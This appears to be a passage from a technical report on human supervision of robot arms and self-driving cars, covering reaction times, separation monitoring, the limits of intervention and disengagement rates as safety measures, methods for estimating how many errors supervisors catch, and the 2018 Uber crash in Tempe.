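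The two accounts of the experiment also differ on how participants stopped the robot. The conference paper by Helander and colleagues says they pushed a stop button, but Helander and Karwan's longer report says they released the button they were already holding. If the longer report is right, the 0.53 seconds don't include the time to reach for another button. Based on Collins's measurements, reaching for a separate emergency stop on the pendant would add 0.11 to 0.17 seconds, in which a robot moving at 25 centimetres per second would travel about 3 to 4 centimetres.

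People also misjudge how much space they need. Helander and Karwan describe an experiment by Nagamachi in which people stood as close to an approaching robot arm as they thought was safe. When the arm moved at 46 centimetres per second, the median distance they chose was 19.5 centimetres. At 14 centimetres per second, they let it come within 1.3 centimetres, which it covers in less than a tenth of a second. The men in the pilot experiment let the arm travel 6 centimetres at about that speed before they stopped it. A slow robot can therefore be dangerous partly because people feel safe standing very close to it.

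Stopping the arm is also safer than trying to steer it away in a hurry, because a stop button doesn't require the supervisor to choose a direction. Gray Cobb had people describe and control a robot arm's movements from different positions around it. The same movement could look different from another side, and when people didn't recognise that it appeared reversed, they tended to choose the wrong control. How people perceived the movement mattered more than the design of the controls. In an emergency, a supervisor using a joystick may therefore push the arm further towards the thing they want to protect.

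### Reactions to errors nobody announced

In the overrun experiments, people knew what kind of error to expect. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022) recorded how people's faces responded to an error they hadn't been warned about. Twenty-three participants believed they were teaching a robot arm to unpack boxes of pasta. The researchers had programmed the arm to place the first box correctly and drop the second.

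The first visible change in a participant's face came 0.5 seconds after the error on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68 seconds. Two people showed no visible reaction, although all 23 said afterwards that they had seen the error.

This time and the similarly short response to an expected overrun measure different things. Here, timing started when someone reviewing the video was completely certain that an error was happening, which may be later than its first visible sign. It ended at a change of expression, before any decision to intervene or movement towards a button. A dropped box is also easy to notice. In the same researchers' later study of bench assembly and packing, people took several seconds to report errors unprompted.

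Some errors can be recognized early. In a follow-up task, a robot sorted pipes and joints into labelled bins, and one participant's face changed before the reviewer was certain that the robot was making a mistake. The direction of the arm may have shown which bin it was heading for. In such cases a supervisor can begin to respond before the harmful part of the movement, which helps more than any reduction in the supervisor's hand movement.

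A camera could in principle trigger the stop if a person's face reacts before their hand does. Stiber and colleagues built software that detects errors from facial movements. In tests on the recordings, it detected every error that participants had visibly reacted to, but it took about 3.25 seconds to do so. In that time, an arm moving at 25 centimetres per second would travel about 81 centimetres. The software also raised 0.61 false alarms per trial.

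Much of the delay comes from a safeguard against brief twitches. The software classifies the face three times a second and adds up the results over a window of 11 readings. Each reading counts for at most 1, and the total has to reach 6, so even a very clear expression has to last about two seconds to register. A lower threshold would be faster but would mistake more twitches for errors. At this speed, the software could help a robot detect that it has put something in the wrong bin, but it would be a poor substitute for an emergency stop.

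### Stopping the robot automatically

Speed-and-separation monitoring takes the person out of the delay. Sensors such as laser scanners track people near the robot, and a computer stops the robot when someone comes too close. Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, examine the rule for the minimum distance in ISO's technical specification on robots that share a workspace with people. In a simplified form with constant speeds, it is

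S = v_h (t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + B + C + Z.

The first term is how far the person walks, at speed v_h, while the system responds (t_r) and the robot brakes (t_s). The second is how far the robot moves, at speed v_r, before it starts to brake. B is the robot's braking distance, C allows for a person's reach, and Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot approaches at 1 metre per second. Let the system respond in 0.1 seconds, let the robot brake as in the first table, which takes 0.2 seconds, and let C and Z add up to 0.2 metres. Then

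S = 1.6 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.88 metres.

If a supervisor had to press the button instead, with a delay of 0.8 seconds, the same calculation would give 2.7 metres. A supervisor can also get bored or distracted, which isn't a risk with a sensor. The sensor therefore lets the robot work safely much closer to people than if it relied on a supervisor to stop it.

*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* describes tests of a system that uses a laser sensor to keep a robot arm a safe distance from people. The arm moved at 0.2 metres per second towards a person, who approached at either 0.4 or 1.6 metres per second. In the slower test, the arm slowed down, then stopped as the two came close, and started again when the person moved away. The system also responded when someone only reached in with a hand.

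Automatic monitoring is especially useful when a person has misunderstood why a robot is standing still. Gray Cobb recounts a fatal accident in Japan in 1981. A robot had stopped because the door of the machine it was loading had jammed. A worker entered the area, repaired the door and switched everything back on. The robot received the signal it had been waiting for, moved forward and crushed him against the machine. A faster stop button would probably not have saved him, because nobody at the controls could see the danger. A working separation monitor should have kept the robot still while he was beside it.

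But the monitor compares only positions and speeds, so the only hazard it detects is a person too close to the arm. If the arm tips coffee over a laptop when nobody is nearby, the monitor won't stop it. Engineers could add a forbidden zone above the laptop, but they would have to know in advance that the laptop would be there and that a mug above it was a problem. The monitor can also stop a useful movement, such as handing the mug to someone who is reaching for it.

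A supervisor can recognise both situations even if nobody specified them beforehand. It therefore makes sense to let the automatic system prevent collisions with people, since it is fast enough to do so, and to slow the robot down wherever only a supervisor would recognise the error.

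## What an intervention rate does and does not measure

Slowing a robot down helps only if the supervisor recognises the error. Engineers therefore need to know the catch rate, the share of harmful errors that the supervisor stops before the harm occurs. Robot-learning papers usually report a different number, the intervention rate, which is the amount of intervention divided by a stated amount of operation. A low intervention rate can mean that the robot seldom needs help, or that the supervisor is missing errors because they are distracted, for example by their phone.

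### Three ways to count the same hour

Suppose a robot arm spends an hour putting mugs on a shelf, one a minute, while a supervisor watches. The supervisor takes over 12 times for 15 seconds each, spread over 9 of the 60 attempts. The engineers then retrain the policy and repeat the hour-long run. This time the supervisor takes over 30 times for 2 seconds each, spread over 24 attempts.

| Unit | Before retraining | After retraining |
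|---|---|---|
| Share of control steps under human control | 5% | 1.7% |
| Share of episodes (attempts) with a takeover | 15% | 40% |
| Takeovers per hour | 12 | 30 |

The robot needs a third as much help as before when help is measured in control steps, but two and a half times as much when it is measured in takeovers. Control steps show how long the supervisor spends controlling the robot. The share of episodes with an intervention matters more to a warehouse manager deciding how many jobs the robot can finish alone, and takeovers per hour matter most if each interruption is disruptive.

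An hourly intervention rate needs a definition of which hours count. If a person controls the robot half the time, the rate per hour of autonomous operation is twice the rate per hour of total operation.

The number of takeovers and the share of steps under human control can also change by different amounts in real training runs. While two robot arms learned to put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket, the supervisor took over 36 times with the baseline method and 17 times with *Q-OIL*, a drop of 53%. The share of steps under human control fell from 25.2% to 18.1%, a drop of only 28%. If the two runs were about equally long, takeovers lasted about 50% longer on average with *Q-OIL*.

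Two papers that both count control steps can still get different rates from the same data if they average differently. *ReF-HIL* (2026), a method for training robot arms with human help, calculates the human-controlled fraction of each episode and takes the mean. Deng and colleagues divide all intervention steps by all robot steps in their UniIntervene experiments. Suppose a person controls 5 steps of a smooth 100-step episode and 200 steps of a troubled 400-step one. The mean of the two fractions is 27.5%, but the pooled rate is 41% because the longer, troubled episode counts for more.

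A single study can also report two rates that don't obviously match. In *Q-OIL*'s pilot with eight people, about 40,000 of the 200,000 recorded steps (20%) came from interventions, but the random rule in its prediction test implied a rate of 8.4%. The two figures may come from different parts of the data, or one may count something other than steps under human control.

### Recorded rates

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the HIL-SERL paper, reports an intervention rate that eventually reaches 0%. Deng and colleagues measured 34.3% for the same method. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the 0% is a running average over 20 episodes late in training, while the 34.3% covers whole training runs. For example, a rate that fell steadily from 68.6% to 0% would average 34.3%.

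*TRANSIC* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts with a policy trained in simulation and uses human corrections to adapt it to a real robot arm. The paper gives the number of corrections in each set of recorded runs.

| System | Source | Task | Training stage | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | HIL-SERL paper | Several real-arm tasks | End of training | Control steps | 0% |
| HIL-SERL | Deng and colleagues | Five real-arm tasks | All of training | Control steps | 34.3% |
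| UniIntervene | Deng and colleagues | The same five | All of training | Control steps | 14.6% |
| HIL-SERL | Lin and colleagues | Five real-arm tasks, three of them similar to those above | All of training | Control steps | 54.0% |
| UniIntervene | Lin and colleagues | The same five as in the row above | All of training | Control steps | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | Lin and colleagues | The same five as in the row above | All of training | Control steps | 0.8% |
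| Sirius | Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues | Two simulated and two real tasks | Each round of deployment | Control steps | Falls over the rounds (graph only) |
| TRANSIC | Jiang, Wang and colleagues | Four steps in assembling a table | Correcting a simulation-trained policy | Corrections per recorded run | 3.1 to 5.4 |
| Q-OIL | *Q-OIL* | Bottle into backpack pocket | Tuning a pretrained policy | Control steps | 18.1% |
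| Q-OIL | *Q-OIL* | Pouring coffee beans | Tuning a pretrained policy | Control steps | 10.7% |

The systems can't be ranked from the table because their tasks, stages and units differ. UniIntervene's headline result, 57% fewer interventions than HIL-SERL, compares intervention rates of 14.6% and 34.3% in one set of experiments. Comparing 14.6% with the 0% in HIL-SERL's own paper would suggest that HIL-SERL needs fewer interventions, which would be just as misleading.

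TRANSIC's figures are especially hard to compare with the others. Its software prompts the operator at each step to choose whether to intervene, and the robot doesn't make its next move until the operator responds on the keyboard. The operator can still misjudge a movement, but doesn't have to react while the arm is moving. The counts also come from runs that contained corrections, so they can't be used to work out how many runs would have needed no correction.

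Even one method can have very different rates on similar tasks. Deng and Lin worked on both the UniIntervene and the UniIntervene++ experiments, which used the same model of robot arm. Three of the tasks appear in both papers:

| Task | HIL-SERL in the UniIntervene paper | HIL-SERL in the UniIntervene++ paper |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a tube | 30.2% | 39.7% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 30.5% | 63.1% |
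| Folding a towel | 49.8% | 76.6% |

On the whiteboard task, the trained policy succeeded 85% of the time in both papers, although a person had controlled about twice as many of the training steps in the later paper. The set-ups may have differed, or the supervisors may have intervened more readily or kept control for longer.

Both papers report the same intervention rates for UniIntervene, 15.8% on the tube task and 10.9% on the whiteboard task, so the later paper may have reused the earlier measurements. If so, it compares new interventions for HIL-SERL with old ones for UniIntervene, and part of the gap between the two methods could come from a change in how people supervised.

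A rate also depends on who counts as intervening. People controlled only 0.77% of the steps in UniIntervene++, but people and its automated assistants together controlled 56.04%, slightly more than the 54.03% that people controlled under HIL-SERL. The low human rate shows that software took over most of the correcting, but it isn't evidence that the learning policy needed less correction.

### Interventions, errors and misses

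Let E be the number of harmful errors, meaning errors that would cause harm if nobody intervened. Let c be the catch rate and U the number of unnecessary takeovers, in which no harm would have followed. If each caught error takes one intervention, then

interventions = c × E + U.

Two robots can have the same number of interventions but very different numbers of missed errors:

| | Robot A | Robot B |
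|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors | 100 | 50 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 90% |
| Errors caught | 60 | 45 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 20 | 35 |
| Interventions | 80 | 80 |
| Errors missed | 40 | 5 |

Robot A's supervisor misses eight times as many harmful errors as Robot B's, but an engineer who saw only the 80 interventions couldn't tell the robots apart.

Rearranging the equation gives

errors missed = E + U − interventions.

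With E and U fixed, every additional intervention is one fewer missed error. A rising intervention rate can therefore be good news, for instance if a new camera view lets the supervisor spot spills that used to go unnoticed. (The equation leaves out takeovers that come after the harm. They add to the intervention count without preventing anything, so engineers should count them separately.)

"Unnecessary" here means unnecessary for preventing harm. A takeover that frees a stuck arm may still save time and provide useful training data. Deng and colleagues believe that the main burden on humans in this kind of training comes from robots that make no progress, not from dangerous failures. If they are right, most interventions in the experiments belong to U, and the rates in the table mainly measure stalls. A robot that learned to stall less but spilled just as often would then have a much lower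 intervention rate.

### Why a rate falls

Suppose Robot A's interventions drop from 80 to 50 over the same number of attempts. At least two explanations fit:

| | At first | Better robot | Less attentive supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Interventions | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Errors missed | 40 | 20 | 60 |

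With a better robot, the supervisor misses half as many errors as before. With a less attentive supervisor, the misses go up by half.

Misplaced trust lowers the intervention rate, as inattention does, and can lower it further. In the earlier signal-detection example, the supervisor who wrongly believed that the robot had improved would intervene about 2,400 times in 100,000 judgements instead of 17,500, a drop of 86%, although the robot was making as many errors as before. A company that rewarded its supervisors for low intervention rates would encourage this drop.

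In HIL-SERL's training procedure, the operator intervenes often at first to show the robot how to solve the task from various positions, then less often as the policy improves. According to the HIL-SERL paper, the policy learns faster when the operator makes specific corrections and otherwise lets the robot explore. The intervention rate may therefore fall partly because the operator is deliberately holding back.

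The same caution applies to the paper's HG-DAgger baseline. The researchers take its unsteady intervention rate as a sign that the policy wasn't steadily improving, but they also aimed to give it about as many interventions per episode as HIL-SERL. They acknowledge that HG-DAgger's success rate during training probably overstated how well the policy itself performed, because humans intervened often.

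The tests without a supervisor are much better evidence than the intervention rate that HIL-SERL improved the robot. The HIL-SERL policy inserted a memory card successfully in all 100 trials, and the HG-DAgger policy in 29. Deng and colleagues, Lin and colleagues and *ReF-HIL* also tested their final policies without human help. When a policy does well in such tests, a falling intervention rate is much more likely to reflect a better robot.

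They can't show how many errors the supervisor missed during training, though, and a test detects only what its definition of success counts as failure. In one of Deng and colleagues' tasks, the arm had to pick up an aubergine without disturbing the objects around it, so knocking one aside counted as a failure. If success had meant only lifting the aubergine, an arm that knocked other objects aside on every attempt could still have scored 100%.

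### A fair measure of effort

The intervention rate is a reasonable measure of human effort if the task, the supervisor and the rules for stepping in stay the same. The catch rate should then change little, so a method that needs fewer interventions probably causes fewer problems for the person to solve. Deng and colleagues used the same robot, camera positions and hand controller for every method, so none of these can explain the differences in their results. A stronger test would also switch between methods in random order without telling the supervisor which one was running. Otherwise the supervisor might give the new method more time to recover, or be tired by the time the last method runs.

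A fall in interventions is more convincing when several measures show it. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues plotted three measures for Sirius on a simulated task of fitting a nut onto a column: the share of control steps that were interventions, the number of interventions per run and their average length. All three fell over the rounds. A fall in the share of steps, by itself, could have meant only that the supervisor was making shorter corrections.

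An intervention rate does not measure the effort of watching. In Sirius, each round of deployment ended when the number of corrective steps reached a third of the number of steps in the original demonstrations. If there were 3,000 demonstration steps, a round would end after 1,000 corrective steps. That takes 5,000 steps at an intervention rate of 20% and 20,000 at 5%, so at the lower rate the supervisor steers the same amount per round but watches for four times as long. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues call the share of interventions a "simplistic" measure of workload and recommend studying mental workload directly.

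UniIntervene++ is a more extreme case. Its longest training run, on moving a ring, lasted 131 minutes, and a person controlled 0.30% of the steps, or about 24 seconds. A person could take over at any time as a safety measure, so someone presumably had to be ready to act for the rest of the run.

### Missed errors and reaction times in the papers

A paper could give some idea of the catch rate by reporting how many errors the supervisor missed, or how quickly they responded to the ones they noticed. The main metrics in the HIL-SERL, TRANSIC, UniIntervene, UniIntervene++, ReF-HIL and Q-OIL experiments include neither. They cover success, human effort and, in some cases, speed.

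In the 2023 Sirius paper, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues observed that their operator took about 2 seconds on average to respond to undesirable behaviour, and they used this figure to decide how many steps before a takeover to discard. In 2 seconds, an arm moving at 25 centimetres per second travels half a metre. In the 1980s pilot experiment, men watching for an expected overrun stopped an arm moving at that speed in about 0.3 seconds. But the 2-second figure is an informal observation, and an average reaction time can't include errors that nobody reacted to.

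Among the more recent papers, the one by Zhu and colleagues came closest to recording misses, because its highest delay level included takeovers that came too late to save the run.

Only one of these eight papers gives a reaction time in seconds, and none has a general count of missed errors as a main metric, so readers can't work out catch rates for the systems in the table. The group is small and was chosen because the papers report or use interventions, and therefore can't establish how common such measurements are across robotics.

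### Planting faults

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to make the robot err on purpose and count how often the supervisor stops it. Robotics researchers already create suitable faults for other reasons. In the HIL-SERL experiments, people forced the gripper open mid-task to see whether the policy would recover. Jiang, Wang and colleagues introduced perception errors and a poorly performing controller to see whether corrections could compensate for them. These disturbances would also test a supervisor who was watching and didn't know they were coming.

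The engineers need to make the planted faults harmless, for example by using an empty mug and an old laptop. They also need to include faults that are hard to see, such as a smooth movement to the wrong shelf. If 90% of the planted faults are dropped mugs but most of the robot's real errors are hard to see, the measured catch rate will be too high.

Planting faults too frequently also inflates the result, because a supervisor who expects errors intervenes more readily. A supervisor who sees a planted fault every minute may do very well in the test and much worse during ordinary operation.

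Suppose the supervisor catches all n planted faults. The true miss rate q may still be above zero. If the faults are independent, the chance of catching them all is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

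| Planted faults, all caught | Rule of three | Exact upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |

Catching 30 planted faults out of 30 shows only that the supervisor probably misses fewer than one in ten. To support a claim that the supervisor catches 99% of faults, the supervisor must catch about 300 in a row, which would take 50 hours at one planted fault every 10 minutes. A single miss raises the upper bound on the miss rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of planted faults, so the engineers would need roughly 470 faults to support the same claim.

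The rule also applies to robots. HIL-SERL's 100 successes in 100 trials on a task are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. It completed the full furniture assembly in all 10 trials, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%.

It is a strong assumption that whether a person catches one fault is independent of whether they catch the next. If one supervisor catches 300 faults while alert, that is weak evidence of how well a tired colleague would do at the end of a night shift. Spreading the same number of faults over several people and times of day gives a more useful estimate.

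### Reviewing the recordings

Reviewers can also look for errors in recordings of normal operation, so nobody has to invent faults. They should not know when the supervisor took over, because they would then know where to look. One way to hide this is to cut the recordings into short clips that end before any takeover and mix them with clips in which nobody intervened.

Reviewers miss errors as well, but two of them working independently can estimate how many they both missed. Suppose the first finds n₁ errors, the second finds n₂, and m errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found a fraction m/n₁ of the errors on the first reviewer's list. If that is also the fraction they found of all N errors, then n₂/N = m/n₁, which gives

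N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

For example, if one reviewer finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. Together they found 46 different errors, so they probably both missed about 4. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and count how many in the next catch have marks.

The estimate is too low when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose there are 100 errors, 50 obvious and 50 subtle, and each reviewer finds 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each list then has 45 + 5 = 50 errors. On average, the overlap is 50 × 0.9² + 50 × 0.1² = 41. The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 41 ≈ 61, which is 39 too few. The reviewers agree mainly because they both found the obvious errors, so their agreement makes the estimate look more reliable than it is.

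If the supervisor had caught 40 of the 100 errors, the catch rate would appear to be 40/61, or 66%, instead of 40%. Adding a third reviewer of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. Giving one reviewer different information, such as the forces on the gripper or a camera angle the supervisor didn't have, would help more, because that reviewer might see errors the supervisor couldn't.

### Replaying without the takeover

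A reviewer may agree that a movement looked wrong but not know whether it would have caused damage. The recording doesn't show this because the takeover cut the movement short. To find out, engineers can recreate the moment before the takeover in a simulator and let the same policy continue.

Suppose evaluators replay the supervisor's 80 takeovers of Robot A without the supervisor stepping in, and harm follows in 60 cases. The other 20 takeovers were unnecessary. If the records also show 40 harmful errors that the supervisor didn't stop, the catch rate is 60/(60 + 40) = 60%. Those 40 errors aren't in the replays, so they have to be counted from damage reports or a review of the recordings. Any harmful error that nobody found would make the catch rate look better than it was.

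A replay may not end the same way every time, because the policy may choose its actions partly at random and the simulator can't match the original position exactly. If the mug spills in 7 out of 10 replays, engineers can count that takeover as 0.7 of a caught error. They also have to decide how long to let a replay run, since a bad grip may take 20 seconds to cause a spill.

Replaying on the physical robot avoids simulator errors but makes it harder to recreate the scene. Jiang, Wang and colleagues used photographs to return objects to the same starting positions for each method they tested. This works for a table leg lying still, but not for a mug slipping from a moving gripper, because the motion would have to be recreated too.

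How well a simulator replay works depends on the kind of harm. It is easier to calculate whether two cars would have touched, as Waymo did for takeovers in its self-driving cars, than whether coffee would have spilled from a tilted mug.

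## Takeovers and long watches in self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have the longest public record of takeovers, and much of it comes from California. When automated driving ends and the test driver takes over, the industry calls it a disengagement. The driver may take over after the software detects a fault and alerts them, or without any alert.

### What California counted

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report their disengagements every year. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* mainly covered cases where the technology had detected a failure or where safe operation required the driver to take over.

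Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the first reports, which cover September 2014 to November 2015. The companies drove 460,097 miles in autonomous mode, 92% of them in Google's cars. Google reported about 1.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles, and Mercedes-Benz reported 980, or nearly one a mile. Tesla reported none and supplied no other data.

Google's 900-fold lead in these figures is a poor measure of how much better its software was. Google counted a driver's takeover only if safety had required it, while test drivers in general were told to take over whenever they felt the need, including for a more comfortable ride. The companies also chose their own roads. A company that tests on quiet suburban streets will report fewer disengagements than one that tests the same software in a city centre, and may learn less.

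The number of entries grew quickly. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* counted 5,326 entries up to January 2017, and *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* reports that a later analysis by Boggs and colleagues covered 159,840. When the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the figures for the year to November 2025, covering more than 9 million test miles, it warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies. The DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) adds that the reports leave out cars operating under deployment permits, which companies need for commercial service.

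California dropped its requirement to report disengagements in the rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies will instead report system failures, hard braking, immobilised vehicles, crashes and miles travelled. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department argues that disengagement reports gave no meaningful safety insight because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. The department's reading of the old rule is broader than the wording suggests, and broader than Google's. If companies differed as much over what to report, their disengagement rates could not have been comparable.

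The new reports may leave out some of the takeovers that matter most for measuring supervision. A company has to report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably. If every sensor is working but the software misjudges where a cyclist is going, and the driver brakes in time, the company may not have to report the takeover. The hard-braking reports cover only braking in autonomous mode, so the driver's own braking may not appear there either.

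### How quickly test drivers take control

Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact reaction times in their first reports. Other companies gave only upper limits, such as "less than 1 second", which Dixit and colleagues could not use.

| Company | Takeovers after a system failure | Mean reaction time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 165 | 0.83 s | 0.53 s |
| Mercedes-Benz | 487 | 0.84 s | 0.90 s |

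A car at 45 miles per hour, or 20 metres per second, covers about 17 metres in 0.83 seconds. The slow responses matter more than the average. Mercedes-Benz's standard deviation is larger than its mean, and since reaction times can't be negative, a few must have been very long. If the times followed a log-normal distribution, about 8% of Mercedes-Benz's takeovers and 4% of Google's took more than 2 seconds, long enough for the car to travel 40 metres.

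California measured the time from the car's alert to the moment the driver took manual control. The figures therefore show how fast a trained person responds to an alert, but they don't include the time the same person would need to notice an error without one, such as the car misjudging a cyclist.

Reaction times rose slightly as the companies drove more miles. The correlation with cumulative miles was 0.161 for Google and 0.122 for Mercedes-Benz. Both are statistically significant, but miles driven account for less than 3% of the variation for either company. Dixit and colleagues attribute the rise to growing trust in the cars. This is plausible, but they did not measure trust. Reaction times could also have risen because the companies hired new drivers or because the remaining failures were less urgent.

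They also found that months with more automatic disengagements per mile had more manual ones (a correlation of 0.73), and concluded that drivers who had seen the system fail trusted it less. But difficult roads and immature software would increase both kinds of disengagement. If they pooled Google's data with Mercedes-Benz's, the huge difference between the two companies' rates could by itself produce much of the correlation.

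### From taking the wheel to being safe

A driver can take the wheel within a second and still crash. In three of the 12 accidents that Dixit and colleagues list, the driver had switched off autonomous mode a few moments earlier. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) mentions an Uber test driver who took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. That may have been the best outcome available, but in a record of reaction times it would look like a normal takeover.

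Braking can take longer than responding to an alert. Police tests for the same investigation found that Uber's test car could brake at an average of 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity. From 44 miles per hour, it would need 2.1 seconds to stop. With the average response time of 0.83 seconds added, the car would take about 3 seconds to stop after the alert and travel about 38 metres.

Some failures don't leave that much time. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds after its automated driving system shut down, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A person in the driver's seat with an average reaction time would have had about 1.7 seconds left. That might be enough time to steer back into the lane, but not to stop from 44 miles per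 hour.

To recover, the driver also has to work out where the other cars are and judge whether there is room to swerve. A driver who was looking elsewhere has to do this while already steering.

### Replaying Waymo's takeovers

In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) estimated what the takeovers prevented by simulating what Waymo's cars would have done without them. Their data cover 6.1 million miles with test drivers in the Phoenix area in 2019, and 65,000 miles without a driver in 2019 and the first nine months of 2020.

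For each disengagement, they started a simulated car with the real one's position and speed, fed it the recorded sensor data, and let the same version of the driving software continue. If the simulated car's path overlapped with another road user's recorded path, they replaced that road user's movements with a model's, because the recorded movements were reactions to the test driver. For example, if the test driver speeds up past a pedestrian whom the software would have slowed down for, the car behind has no reason to brake. Replaying the recording unchanged would show that car hitting the simulated one from behind, a collision its driver would probably have avoided.

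The result depends on how well that model predicts people's behavior. Waymo calibrated it on real collisions and near-collisions, but it gives only one response for each situation, while real drivers vary in reaction speed and attentiveness. A near miss in the simulation might have been a collision with a slower driver. In one case, Schwall and colleagues assumed that a driver going the wrong way at night was too impaired or tired to swerve. They call the simulations informative but not definitive. The simulated car must also brake like the real one, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says the company checks this on closed courses.

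The abstract of Schwall and colleagues' paper reports 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated. Two of the 29 also actually happened, after the driver had taken over. Schwall and colleagues counted them under their simulated outcomes because they would have been somewhat worse without the takeover. There were therefore 20 actual contacts and 27 that happened only in simulation, so dividing 29 by 47 would overstate the share that the drivers prevented.

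One of the 20 actual contacts also has to come out, because it involved a car with nobody in the driver's seat. That leaves 19 contacts that happened with a test driver present and 27 that the driver prevented:

27 / (27 + 19) = 59%.

With so few events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 72%, even if the simulations are all correct.

Google's first-year figures give a similar share. Google simulated 69 manual takeovers and found that 13 would have ended in a collision if the driver had not taken over. Its cars had nine accidents over the same period, so the drivers prevented roughly 13 of 22 potential accidents, again 59%. With numbers this small, the close match is partly luck, and some of the nine accidents may also be among the 13.

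This share isn't quite the catch rate, which counts the robot's own harmful errors. Nearly all of Waymo's 47 events involved a mistake by another road user, and how many the driver could prevent depended heavily on what kind of mistake it was:

| Type of contact | Actual outcome | Simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end collision | 14 | 2 |
| Vehicles crossing or turning | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
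| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching the stationary car | 1 | 2 |

(The table follows the paper's count of 18 and 29, so two of the simulated outcomes were also real contacts.) In all 14 actual rear-end collisions, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. In eight of them the Waymo car was stopped, and an alert driver could have done little to avoid being hit. By contrast, drivers prevented nearly all the potential collisions with crossing or turning vehicles, where they could see the danger ahead and brake or give way. The share would be well above 59% without the contacts that no supervisor could have stopped.

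However, the study counts only contacts. If a test driver missed a serious error, such as the car running a red light at an empty junction, the total would not include it. Waymo also ran the simulations itself, with its own unpublished models of human behaviour.

The paper counts every end of autonomous mode as a disengagement, whatever the reason, and less than 0.1% of them led to a simulated contact. Since there were 27 such contacts, there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles. Of Google's 69 safety-related takeovers, 19% would have ended in a collision. Most of the difference probably comes from what each study counted as a disengagement.

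### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour with one test driver aboard. NTSB investigators reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the driver.

| Time before impact | Driving system | Test driver |
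|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down |
| 5.6 s | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2–2.7 s | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
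| 1.2 s | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 s before impact |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and starts to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system detected the woman early enough but never predicted where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its test drivers to expect them.

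Uber had added the one-second pause so that the car wouldn't brake violently for false alarms. During the pause, the driver was supposed to recognise the danger and take over, but the system gave no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. A driver who waited for the alert and then took California's average time to respond would have acted about 0.6 seconds after hitting the pedestrian. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking to avoid possible interference between radars.

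An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. Investigators calculated that the car would have stopped in time if the driver had braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving a curve, when the woman was 74 metres ahead. They seem to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds needed for braking from the time left before impact, which is too strict, because a braking car covers less ground than one at constant speed. Allowing for this, the driver had about 2.6 seconds. (Both figures ignore the time the brakes take to build up force.)

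The driver's phone was streaming a video for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds. On an earlier pass along the same road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight without incident.

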